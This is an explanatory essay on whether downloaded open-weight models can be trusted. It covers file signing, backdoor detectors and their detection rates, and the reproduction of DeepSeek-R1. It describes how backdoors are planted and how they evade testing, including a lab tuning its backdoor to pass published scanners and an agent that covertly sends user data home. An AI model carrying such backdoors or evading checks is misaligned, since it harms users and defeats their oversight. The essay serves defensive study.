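# Independent reproduction and training transparency as grounds for trust in open-weight AI models

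## What a user can and cannot know about downloaded weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately, adapt it and build products on it. Many of the strongest open-weight language models, including DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi, come without their training data or full training code.

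A user therefore cannot tell by looking at such a model whether it has hidden behaviour, meaning behaviour that the developer put in and did not disclose. The model might slant its answers on some political subject. It might also have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding model could write sound code for everyone except users whose files mention a certain company. Researchers and companies have tried or proposed several remedies, from repeating the published training method to running the training inside tamper-resistant hardware. Whether any of these would rule out hidden behaviour in the file a user downloaded depends on exactly what it tests, and understanding that requires knowing how the file is produced.

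### How data and code become weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts a run of tokens into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication by the weights, and arrives at a probability for every token that could come next. Before training the weights are random, so the predictions are worthless. The training code then takes a batch of text from the training data, measures how badly the model predicted each next token (the loss), works out for every weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, and nudges all the weights in the better direction. If $w_t$ is the full set of weights after step $t$ and $b_t$ is the next batch, then

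$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t; b_t)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. (Real training code uses a more elaborate update that also remembers earlier slopes, but the structure is the same.) Each step starts from the result of the one before. So the final weights depend on the starting numbers, on every batch and the order of the batches, and on the pipeline: the code, settings and procedures that carry the whole thing out. A copy of the weights saved at some point along the way is a checkpoint.

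*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, trained a model with 32 billion weights. The first and largest stage, pretraining, covered about 5.5 trillion tokens and took 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors (GPUs) and then 35 days on 1,024. Ai2 next made two shorter runs side by side, on 100 billion tokens each, with data chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and merged the two sets of weights into one. About a day of training on long documents followed. Post-training, which shapes how a model answers and reasons, took about nine more days. The team trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training code rewards successful attempts. The team ran each of these stages several times with different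 settings. The training took about 56 days in total and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A complete account of the training must include the choices people made at several points between the data and the final file.

A file of weights is a very long list of numbers. An ordinary program that leaks a user's documents must contain instructions to do so, which a reviewer can in principle find, but a file of weights contains no such instructions. Spain's publicly funded ALIA-40b has 40,433,885,184 weights in 48 layers, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA-40b Model Card* (2025), and a single answer draws on billions of them at once. Nothing in the file marks which weights produce which behaviour, or which documents shaped them. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), an ETH Zurich review of how transparency affects the security of language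 models, describes this as the lack of a clear semantic link between weights and behaviour. It adds that the same opacity may hamper attackers, who cannot foresee exactly what an example planted in the training data will do. Tools for detecting backdoors exist, but they miss some.

### Levels of release

Zingg and colleagues sort releases by three components. With open weights, anyone can download the model and run it. With open data, the developer publishes all or much of the training data from every stage, including post-training, or at least pointers precise enough for others to rebuild most of it. With an open pipeline, the developer publishes documentation and the code for processing the data, training, post-training, evaluating and running the model. Some developers add settings, checkpoints and training logs, but there is no agreement on which of these an open pipeline requires. A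 model with all three is fully transparent.

DeepSeek V4 is a current example of weights alone.

Developers more rarely release weights and training data without the training pipeline. Locai Labs' *Jupiter-N-120B*, released in April 2026, comes close. Locai post-trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super on nine datasets to add Welsh and other abilities, and pointed users to all nine, but NVIDIA released only part of the data behind Nemotron itself.

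ALIA-40b has open weights, and the Barcelona centre also publishes the model's training scripts and configuration files and names each data source. But it compiled some of those collections internally, and OSOR's *Case Study on ALIA* (2026) for the European Commission explains that the centre obtained others through specific permissions or legal agreements.

Olmo 3 has all three components. Ai2 released the actual mix of tokens used in training, along with the code, intermediate checkpoints and logs. Ai2 (2026) has since added Olmo Hybrid, a fully open family of 7-billion-parameter models.

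A developer could release "a large part of the training data" and still conceal the source of hidden behaviour. A few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and a dishonest developer would put them in the part that stays private. A missing few per cent probably matters little, though, if the aim is only to rebuild the model's abilities.

Governments have begun to use a similar vocabulary. On 29 May 2026, as the Open Source Initiative (2026) reports, the digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a text that it had helped to draft. The G7's *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language* (2026) has four tiers. The lower two, "Weights Available AI" and "Open Weights AI", differ only in whether the licence restricts use, so moving from one to the other tells a user nothing more about where the weights came from. "Open Source AI" adds the training code, and allows a developer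 to describe the data instead of releasing it where release is legally or technically impossible. Only "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires all of the data. When an industry analyst applied the tiers to 40 prominent downloadable models, in RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, half fell into each of the lower two and none reached the upper two. (RedMonk left Olmo out of the sample as not competitive enough.)

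Weights alone let a user know that the model on their own machine has not changed, so any earlier test results on it still apply. By contrast, a company that serves a model over the internet can replace it without notice.

### Four possible culprits

If a downloaded model misbehaves when some trigger appears, any of four parties could have caused it, according to the threat models that Zingg and colleagues set out.

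- An outsider may have poisoned public data, that is, planted training examples that give a model unwanted behaviour. The outsider posts them on forums, websites or code repositories that developers are likely to collect from, without knowing whether or when anyone will collect them.
- A redistributor may have taken the released weights, altered them and passed them on as the original, for instance through a copy of the official download page.
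- An insider at the lab may have tampered with the data, the code or the weights, and got the change past colleagues' reviews and pre-release tests. An engineer could add post-training examples that make the model more likely to write insecure code.
- The lab itself may have done it. It could, for example, release an agent (a model that acts on a user's computer) that covertly sends the user's data home.

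An honest lab can help protect users from outsiders, redistributors and insiders by screening its data, restricting access and reviewing changes. If the lab itself plants malicious material, it also supplies all the documentation the user relies on. Finding the material may not establish who planted it. A lab whose published data contains poisoned documents can say it scraped them from the web in good faith, and outsiders would find it hard to prove otherwise.

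### What a hash or signature proves

A user can easily and reliably check whether a redistributor has altered the weights by comparing cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The lab publishes the hash of its weights, and the user computes the hash of the download. If the two match, the user has the file that the lab hashed. The user needs to get the published hash from a trustworthy source, because whoever builds a fake download page can put the altered file's hash on it.

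A digital signature deals with that weakness. The lab signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Since a model usually consists of many files, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that developers sign a manifest, a list of every file's hash. The user's software checks the manifest's signature, recomputes each file's hash, and accepts the model only if all the hashes match.

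Google (2025), with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, released a stable software library for signing models. It supports Sigstore, a set of tools that ties a signature to a developer's verified identity and records the signature in a public log. Google argues that the log prevents a developer from quietly giving one user a different file from everybody else's. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has since made the signature format a standard.

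Signing protects the file only between signing and checking. If an outsider's poisoned forum post shaped the weights, an insider altered them before signing, or the lab built in a backdoor on purpose, the lab's signature will still be valid. Google says its guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Google (2023) had earlier said that signatures would expose attacks like PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a tampered model passed as the original, but conceded that signing "cannot answer every question" users have about a model.

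CoSAI proposes two partial extensions to signing. It advises developers to sign a model as early as possible, at the end of training as well as at publication, because an insider could change the weights in between. This helps against an insider who edits the finished file, but not against one who secretly added examples to the training data weeks earlier. CoSAI also wants developers to sign statements about the process and inputs they used to make a model. The signature proves who made the statement, but not that it is true. CoSAI's answer is that users will stop trusting a developer whose statement turns out to be false. This is reasonable, but it requires somebody who can find out, and outsiders currently have no practical way to do so for the largest models.

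Many people run copies that third parties have compressed or otherwise modified. Such a copy is a new file with new hashes, so whoever made it has to sign it in their own name. Its users depend on that person as well as on the lab.

### Four claims about a model

"This model is trustworthy" can mean several things, and arguments about open models often slide from one to another. Four claims need separating.

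- The recipe claim: the published method can produce the reported abilities.
- The provenance claim: these exact weights came from the stated data and code and nothing else.
- The clean-input claim: the stated data and code contain nothing planted.
- The behaviour claim: the model does not misbehave on any input.

A remedy is evidence only for the claims it tests. A valid signature, for instance, establishes which file the four claims are about but tests none of them.

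The recipe claim and the provenance claim are especially easy to confuse. For example, a lab could release a mathematics model along with a method for training it. If three universities follow the method and get models that score as well as the lab's, the recipe claim is true. But suppose that before releasing its weights, the lab trained them for one more hour on 500 undisclosed examples that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt names a certain bank. The provenance claim is then false, because the lab used more than the stated data and code to produce the released weights. The lab's users are still exposed to the backdoor, even though the universities' models don't have it and score just as well.

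Likewise, one of the other claims can be true while another is false. A lab may honestly publish its data and code even though the data includes a poisoned forum post written by an outsider, so the provenance claim can hold when the clean-input claim fails. A lab may also train honestly on clean data and still produce a model that sometimes gives harmful answers, since language models produce text that was never in their training data.

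Planted behaviour can be ruled out in two ways. The first is to establish both the provenance claim and the clean-input claim. If the weights came only from the stated inputs, and those inputs contain nothing planted, then none of the four culprits could have planted anything. Either claim alone leaves a way to plant behaviour. The second is to establish the behaviour claim directly, which would require only the weights and make the model's history irrelevant. This is difficult because the claim must hold on every input. ALIA-40b accepts up to 32,768 tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000, which allows roughly $10^{177{,}000}$ different inputs of full length, and a single one of them is enough to trigger a backdoor.

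## What testing and inspecting released weights can show

Users who have the weights on their own machine can test the behaviour claim directly by running the model on as many prompts as they like and examining the answers, which security researchers call black-box testing. They can also do white-box testing, which examines the model's internals, for example by measuring statistics of the weights or recording the numbers that pass between layers as the model runs. Zingg and colleagues count both among the checks that are practical for an outsider.

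An attacker can put ordinary malicious code into a model's files so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends conventional malware scanners against this attack. These scanners can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because it contains no code.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Ordinary tests are good at finding hidden behaviour that is always present. If a lab has trained a model to slant its answers about a particular government, anyone can ask about that government and compare the answers with those of other models. Backdoors are harder to find, because trying more prompts helps only if one of them contains the trigger.

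A rough calculation shows how unlikely that is. Suppose the trigger is three particular words in a row, each of which makes up one in 10,000 words of ordinary text. If words occurred independently of one another, the chance that the trigger starts at any given position would be $(10^{-4})^3 = 10^{-12}$. A user who tries 100,000 prompts of 200 words each covers about $2 \times 10^{7}$ positions, so the chance of hitting the trigger even once is about

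$$2 \times 10^{7} \times 10^{-12} = 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

or one in 50,000. And a hit would produce one bad answer among 100,000. If that answer is a piece of subtly insecure code, somebody still has to notice it.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a backdoor often responds to an approximate trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) fed backdoored models random selections of the trigger's tokens, which could set off the backdoor in all three model families they tried. In the smallest model, a version of Google's Gemma with 270 million weights, a single token was enough about half the time. If any two neighbouring words of the three in the example above were enough, the same 100,000 prompts would contain 0.4 hits on average, and the chance of at least one would be $1 - e^{-0.4}$, or about 33%. So ordinary testing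 could reveal a crudely made backdoor, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model further until it ignored approximate triggers.

Testers can also write prompts to check a specific suspicion. Someone who worries that a model treats a certain company's code differently can put the company's name in the prompt and see what happens. But this requires guessing the trigger, and some triggers are very unlikely to occur to a tester. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, give the example of a backdoor that responds to the year being 2028. Few people testing a model in 2026 would mention that year, but many prompts would include it by 2028. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, also warn that typical evaluations can fail to detect backdoors.

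### How cheap it is to alter a model

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, showed that bad behaviour can be planted cheaply in an open-weight model. She announced the result on social media, and The Register reported it. According to Digital Trends, which drew on The Register, she first trained a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions, which it did even when told not to. She then tried a more harmful change, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code vulnerable to remote code execution, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The process took roughly an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

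Paxton-Fear's demonstration is good evidence that tampering with a model is easy, but weak evidence about how hard tampering is to detect. Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes her as writing "I did a proper backdoor", but the Digital Trends account mentions no trigger, so it is unclear whether the behaviour was hidden until triggered. If the model wrote vulnerable code for everybody, a user who ran its output through an ordinary code checker would have a good chance of noticing. The account also doesn't name the model or give a success rate. Paxton-Fear altered a finished model, as a dishonest redistributor would, so comparing its hash with the original's would expose the change.

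Patrik Mada of the security company AISLE tested the conditional part more directly. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, he describes adding a backdoor to five open-weight models with different architectures, so that each would insert malicious code only when working on particular software projects. The models otherwise behaved normally. Mada and Paxton-Fear both work for companies with a commercial interest in the problem, but their results fit what academic researchers have found.

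Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) argues that nobody has tools to reliably detect tampering or backdoors in open weights, and calls for independent auditors and provenance standards. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, from the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that Semgrep treats this as a reverse engineering problem when users need integrity, meaning evidence of where the weights came from, training that others can reproduce, and signs of any tampering with the file. Both sides want provenance, so they disagree little in practice. If Semgrep is right about the tools, the next question is whether better ones could solve the problem.

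### Backdoors that no test can find

Cryptographers have proved that no reliable detector can exist for some neural networks, assuming certain mathematical problems are as hard as most experts believe.

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir began this line of work in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They showed, among other results, that a developer can plant a backdoor that users cannot detect if they can only send inputs and read outputs. Roughly, the developer adds a step to the model that checks the input for a valid digital signature and changes the output if it finds one. Only the holder of the private key can make such an input, so no one else could feasibly find one by testing. The result assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, an assumption that all digital signatures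 also rely on.

A user who has the weights could look for the signature-checking step, so Goldwasser and her co-authors gave two more constructions that hide the backdoor even from someone who reads every weight. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) explains that these constructions cover only networks with a single hidden layer, and that "undetectable" means no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The paper also notes that one of the two constructions has a weakness, because an attacker without the secret can manipulate the network more effectively than the backdoor allows.

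Their own paper covers deep networks, and its notion of undetectability holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. The network's first layer takes an input $x$, a list of $n$ whole numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and multiplies it by a table $A$ of random numbers to get a shorter list of $m$ numbers. An honest developer draws $A$ at random and leaves it fixed while training the other layers. A dishonest developer first picks a secret list $z$, in which each of the $n$ entries is $+1$ or $-1$, and then draws $A$ at random subject to the condition that $Az$ is almost zero. For every input it follows that

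$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax.$$

The later layers therefore receive almost the same numbers for $x + z$ as for $x$ and produce almost the same output. The developer can add the pattern $z$ to any image and know that the output will barely change. If a system matches images by comparing these outputs, the developer could use this to create false matches at will.

How well the backdoor is hidden depends on how much the first layer compresses the input. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored weights, which is the largest advantage any test could have in telling them apart, is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that nobody without $z$ can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. The second proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points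 in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the newest encryption standards depend on similar assumptions.

The proofs cover a network only if it meets three conditions. The first layer must be a random compressing table that training does not change. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, without greatly enlarging small differences or erasing large ones. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. To show that such a network can be useful, Bogdanov and colleagues trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. A simple classifier using the network's output identified the garment correctly about 89% of the time. The network's first layer reduces 784 numbers to 256, and $\sqrt{256/784}$ is about 0.57, so the formula implies little concealment at this size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise figure for future work.

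In a separate experiment on single layers, three algorithms searched for a pattern that would bring two outputs close together. The secret pattern brought them hundreds of millions of times closer than the best of the three algorithms did. The authors concede that the proof of statistical undetectability does not cover a backdoor this strong, but they think it plausible that no efficient test would find it.

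Today's language models do not meet the three conditions, partly because training changes their first layer along with the rest. The backdoor also gives only narrow control. It makes two inputs produce nearly the same output, but a lab that wants to plant insecure code needs the trigger to produce a particular and very different output. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) proved a result for a class of language models, but its main tool is a way of scrambling a program so that reading it reveals no more than running it, which Bogdanov and colleagues describe as far too inefficient for practical use. In that result, even the models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled circuits, which would look very odd in a normal release.

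The theorems refute the idea that enough inspection must eventually find whatever is there, but they don't show that anyone could hide an undetectable backdoor in the next Qwen or DeepSeek model. The 2026 construction also gives reason to doubt the clean-input claim. The dishonest developer uses the same training data and weight updates as the honest one and changes only the random starting numbers, so a reviewer could read every training document and find nothing wrong. To rule out this kind of backdoor, a user would need to know how the random numbers were produced, for example by a public generator started from a value the developer did not choose.

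### What detectors catch

The evidence on detecting backdoors in the language models people use is experimental, and some of it is encouraging. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It works without retraining, examples of the trigger or a clean copy for comparison.

Language models memorise some of their training examples, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned ones especially well. To use this, the scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 settings for how to choose each next token. The outputs often include whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then searches the outputs for recurring fragments, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA, and treats each fragment as a possible trigger.

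The scanner puts each candidate trigger in front of ordinary questions and ranks the candidates by three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed when a real trigger is present. The model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, links the trigger's tokens mostly to each other and hardly to the question. The model's next-token probabilities also become more concentrated on a few options, and the answer it would normally have given becomes unlikely. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten highest-ranked candidates substantially changes the model's output.

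The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It had poisoned 45 of them itself and downloaded the other two. The trigger made 41 of the models repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code. For these, the team counted a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of vulnerable code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

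Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival detectors from 2025 on their fixed-sentence models. BAIT, by Shen and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the malicious output instead of the trigger. It uses the model's token probabilities to find sequences in which each token strongly predicts the next, then asks another language model whether the result looks suspicious. ICLScan, by Pang and colleagues, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model picks it up, because models that are already poisoned tend to pick up a new backdoor more easily. Each method caught the following share of backdoored models.

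| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The team that built the best-performing scanner also ran this comparison, and it reports that the other two scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse than their original papers claim. But both have limits that don't depend on who runs the test. BAIT works only when the backdoor produces a fixed output, and it takes longer on models with larger vocabularies. ICLScan requires the tester to know in advance what the backdoor does.

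Microsoft's scanner has a similar problem. It can search for a trigger without knowing what the backdoor does, but its final check needs a way to score the bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. To find a backdoor that slants political answers or sends a user's files to a stranger, someone would first have to write a score for that behaviour.

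The tests also cover a narrow range of attacks. Every tested model got its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, that is, further training on example answers. A backdoor that entered during pretraining or reinforcement learning might leave weaker traces in the model's memory, and the scanner's first step depends on those traces. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, less than half of Olmo 3's 32 billion. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method focuses on fixed triggers and that attackers can build triggers that depend on context instead of an exact string. *MetaBackdoor*, a Microsoft Research paper, shows that a trigger can work without any change to the prompt's text.

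Triggers defined by meaning are especially hard to identify. Qin and colleagues tried to recover them when the defender already knew what the backdoor made the model do. They searched for changes to the model's internal numbers that would produce that behaviour, then compared those changes with internal patterns of known meaning to infer the trigger's meaning. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An ordinary user has a harder task, since they don't know what a backdoor would do or whether the model has one.

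Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who found that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations could accurately separate backdoored behaviour from normal behaviour. The method works only once a prompt has triggered the backdoor, so it is of little use for showing that a model is safe before it is deployed. It could be more useful as an alarm while the model is running, although the attacker's input would already have arrived by then.

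### What a clean scan is worth

How much a clean scan should reassure a user depends on how often backdoored models pass compared with clean ones. In Microsoft's tests 6 of 47 backdoored models passed, as did all 13 clean ones, so

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{backdoor})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{clean})} \approx \frac{6/47}{13/13} \approx 0.13.$$

By Bayes' rule, passing the scan multiplies the odds of a backdoor by this ratio, so a user who thought the chance was 1 in 100 should lower it to about 1 in 780. This is a substantial reduction for a scan that can be run without the lab's cooperation.

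But the figure of 0.13 applies only to backdoors like those in the tests. Suppose the user thinks half of the backdoors a real attacker might use are of kinds the scanner cannot detect. Then about 56% of backdoored models would pass, and the estimate would fall only from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 180. The right proportion is hard to estimate because nobody has a representative sample of real backdoors.

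A positive result is much stronger evidence, since the scanner also returns a working trigger. Anyone can put that trigger in a prompt and see whether the model misbehaves, without trusting the scanner. This check matters because 13 clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Even a scanner with a true rate of 20% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 13 tries. Someone scanning thousands of models in a public repository might therefore get many false alarms, but could check each one.

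The value of a pass also depends on who might have planted the backdoor. An outsider who posts poisoned documents on the web has no control over the rest of the training and cannot test the finished weights before release. A redistributor can test them, but many may not bother. Scanning is useful against both. But a dishonest lab can run every published detector on its own model and adjust the backdoor until the model passes all of them. If it does, its backdoored models pass as often as its clean ones, so the ratio is 1 and the user's estimate stays at 1 in 100.

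## Open-R1 and the reproduction of DeepSeek-R1's training recipe

A clean scan offers little protection against a dishonest lab, so users also have reason to ask how the lab trained its model. One way to investigate is to follow the lab's published method and see whether it works. Many teams have tried this with DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

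### What DeepSeek released and what it withheld

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, of a related experimental model called R1-Zero, and of six smaller models. The technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how DeepSeek made them. R1 and R1-Zero both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights.

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3-Base attempted problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and a program checked the results, so nobody had to write or grade solutions. The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each problem several times and compares the answers with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, GRPO computes

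$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

and changes the weights so that the tokens of answer $i$ become more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Each correct answer then gets $A = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. During training R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

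R1 took more stages. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on a few thousand worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It had this model write many answers, kept the good ones, and added other material to make about 800,000 examples. It then went back to V3-Base, trained it on those examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The six smaller models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the same 800,000 examples. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

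DeepSeek did not release the examples, the reinforcement-learning problems or V3's pretraining data. Meyer (2025) explains in *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner* that DeepSeek outlined its algorithms without releasing the full recipe. A contributor to *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, could not find the code that filtered the data and trained the model. Anyone who wanted to repeat the work had to find substitutes for all of this. DeepSeek gave more detail when *Nature* published a revised version of the report in September 2025.

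### Open-R1's distilled models

Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts most of the world's downloadable models, started the Open-R1 project within days of R1's release. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) sets out three stages:

1. Have R1 write a large set of worked answers and train small models on them, as DeepSeek did for its six smaller models.
2. Rebuild the pure reinforcement-learning stage that produced R1-Zero, using new sets of problems.
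3. Take a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) through the full sequence of stages.

According to Hugging Face's first *Open-R1* update, the team began by checking DeepSeek's reported scores for the six distilled models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its results differed from DeepSeek's by at most 3.3 percentage points, and by at most 1.7 in Hugging Face's later rerun. Gaps on AIME 2024 were as large as 7 points, which is unsurprising for a test of 30 problems. The check used DeepSeek's own weights for the distilled models, not those of R1 itself, and measured only ability.

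Hugging Face then built the OpenR1-Math-220k dataset to replace DeepSeek's unpublished examples. According to Hugging Face's second *Open R1* update (2025), R1 generated at least two answers to each of 400,000 mathematics problems, and a program compared each final answer with the reference answer. The program sometimes rejected correct answers in an unusual format, so Hugging Face used a Llama model to recheck some of the rejected answers, which recovered 28,000 problems. About 220,000 problems with a correct worked answer remained. Each GPU produced 15 answers an hour at first and 25 after a software change, so the 800,000 answers took between 32,000 and 53,000 GPU-hours.

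Hugging Face trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 94,000 of these problems and announced that it matched DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. This overstated the result, since the new model solved 11 problems on AIME 2024 (36.7%) and DeepSeek's solved 13 (43.3%). Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Qwen-7B* later reported new scores, in which the new model trailed on all four tests, including by 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

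Hugging Face's next dataset, Mixture-of-Thoughts, mostly closed the gap. It was released on 26 May 2025 and contains 350,000 of R1's worked answers in mathematics, programming and science. About half are on science, which probably explains why OpenR1-Distill-7B, the model trained on the dataset, did much better on GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Training text from R1 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
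|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek's unpublished set | 51.3 | 93.5 | 52.4 |
| OpenR1-Qwen-7B | 94,000 mathematics problems | 47.0 | 90.6 | 42.4 |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | Mixture-of-Thoughts | 52.7 | 89.0 | 52.8 |

OpenR1-Distill-7B also scored 39.4 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, against 37.4 for DeepSeek's model. Although it trailed by 4.5 points on MATH-500, Hugging Face reasonably declared the first stage complete. *OpenThoughts*, from another project, reports that OpenThinker2-32B was the first model trained on public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-weight model on standard tests.

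Open-R1's most striking result was that its coding model OlympicCoder-32B outscored R1, which had generated its training data, on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Hugging Face's third *Open R1* update (2025) introduces that data as CodeForces-CoTs, nearly 100,000 solutions that R1 wrote to problems from the contest website CodeForces. The team trained OlympicCoder-32B and a smaller model, both based on Qwen coding models, on the C++ solutions. They tested the two alongside more than 40 other models, allowing each 50 submissions per problem, the same limit human contestants had. No model in the comparison reached the score for a bronze medal.

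OlympicCoder can beat R1 here because it specialises. R1 has about 20 times as many weights but has to handle every kind of request, while OlympicCoder was trained ten times on the same contest material. All of these distilled models depend on R1, so they show that R1's text can teach a smaller model to reason, but not how R1 itself learned to reason.

### The stages Open-R1 did not finish

Rebuilding the reinforcement learning would have answered that question more directly. Lewis Tunstall, one of the project's leaders, told Meyer in February 2025 that a first demonstration of the whole post-training method would be ready "in a few weeks".

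Tunstall kept a public log under his username, lewtun (2025), in *Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*. He was trying to reproduce a model that DeepSeek had made by applying reinforcement learning directly to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model. He practised on the 7-billion-weight version, and the first problem was a bug in the program that checked answers. It could not parse plain answers such as "6", and whenever it failed to parse the reference answer, it gave full marks to whatever the model had written. After the bug was fixed, training with the standard settings was unstable. Partway through, the model's answers kept getting longer, and in some runs they became strings of unrelated words.

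By 11 April the training was steadier, but now scores on AIME and MATH-500 rose and then fell while rewards kept rising. Removing the easiest problems helped, and so did switching to another team's published set of competition problems. The log ends there, without a finished model.

Hugging Face never announced that the second stage was complete, and it reported no results for the third. In a copy of the project page from May 2026, the latest news was still the release of Mixture-of-Thoughts a year earlier. Small changes to the code continued after that release. Two software indexes, Ecosyste.ms and SourcePulse (*open-r1 by huggingface*), suggest different dates for the last change, both in the second half of 2025.

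None of this suggests that DeepSeek misdescribed its method. Tunstall's difficulties came from details that an honest outline of a method can leave out, such as how to treat answers that run past the length limit and how much to reward correct formatting.

### Reinforcement-learning reproductions by other teams

Two other teams got further. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B, the base model DeepSeek used for its comparison model, so the scores are fairly easy to compare.

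*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler setup than DeepSeek's. It replaced GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate how well an answer is going. It also dropped a common safeguard that penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting point. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, kept GRPO but changed several parts of it. For instance, it skips any problem where the model's answers are all right or all wrong, since every $A_i$ is then zero and the model would learn nothing.

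| Model, all from Qwen2.5-32B | Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's comparison model | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 48.1 | 92.2 | 55.5 |
| DAPO | Reinforcement learning | 50 | not reported | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

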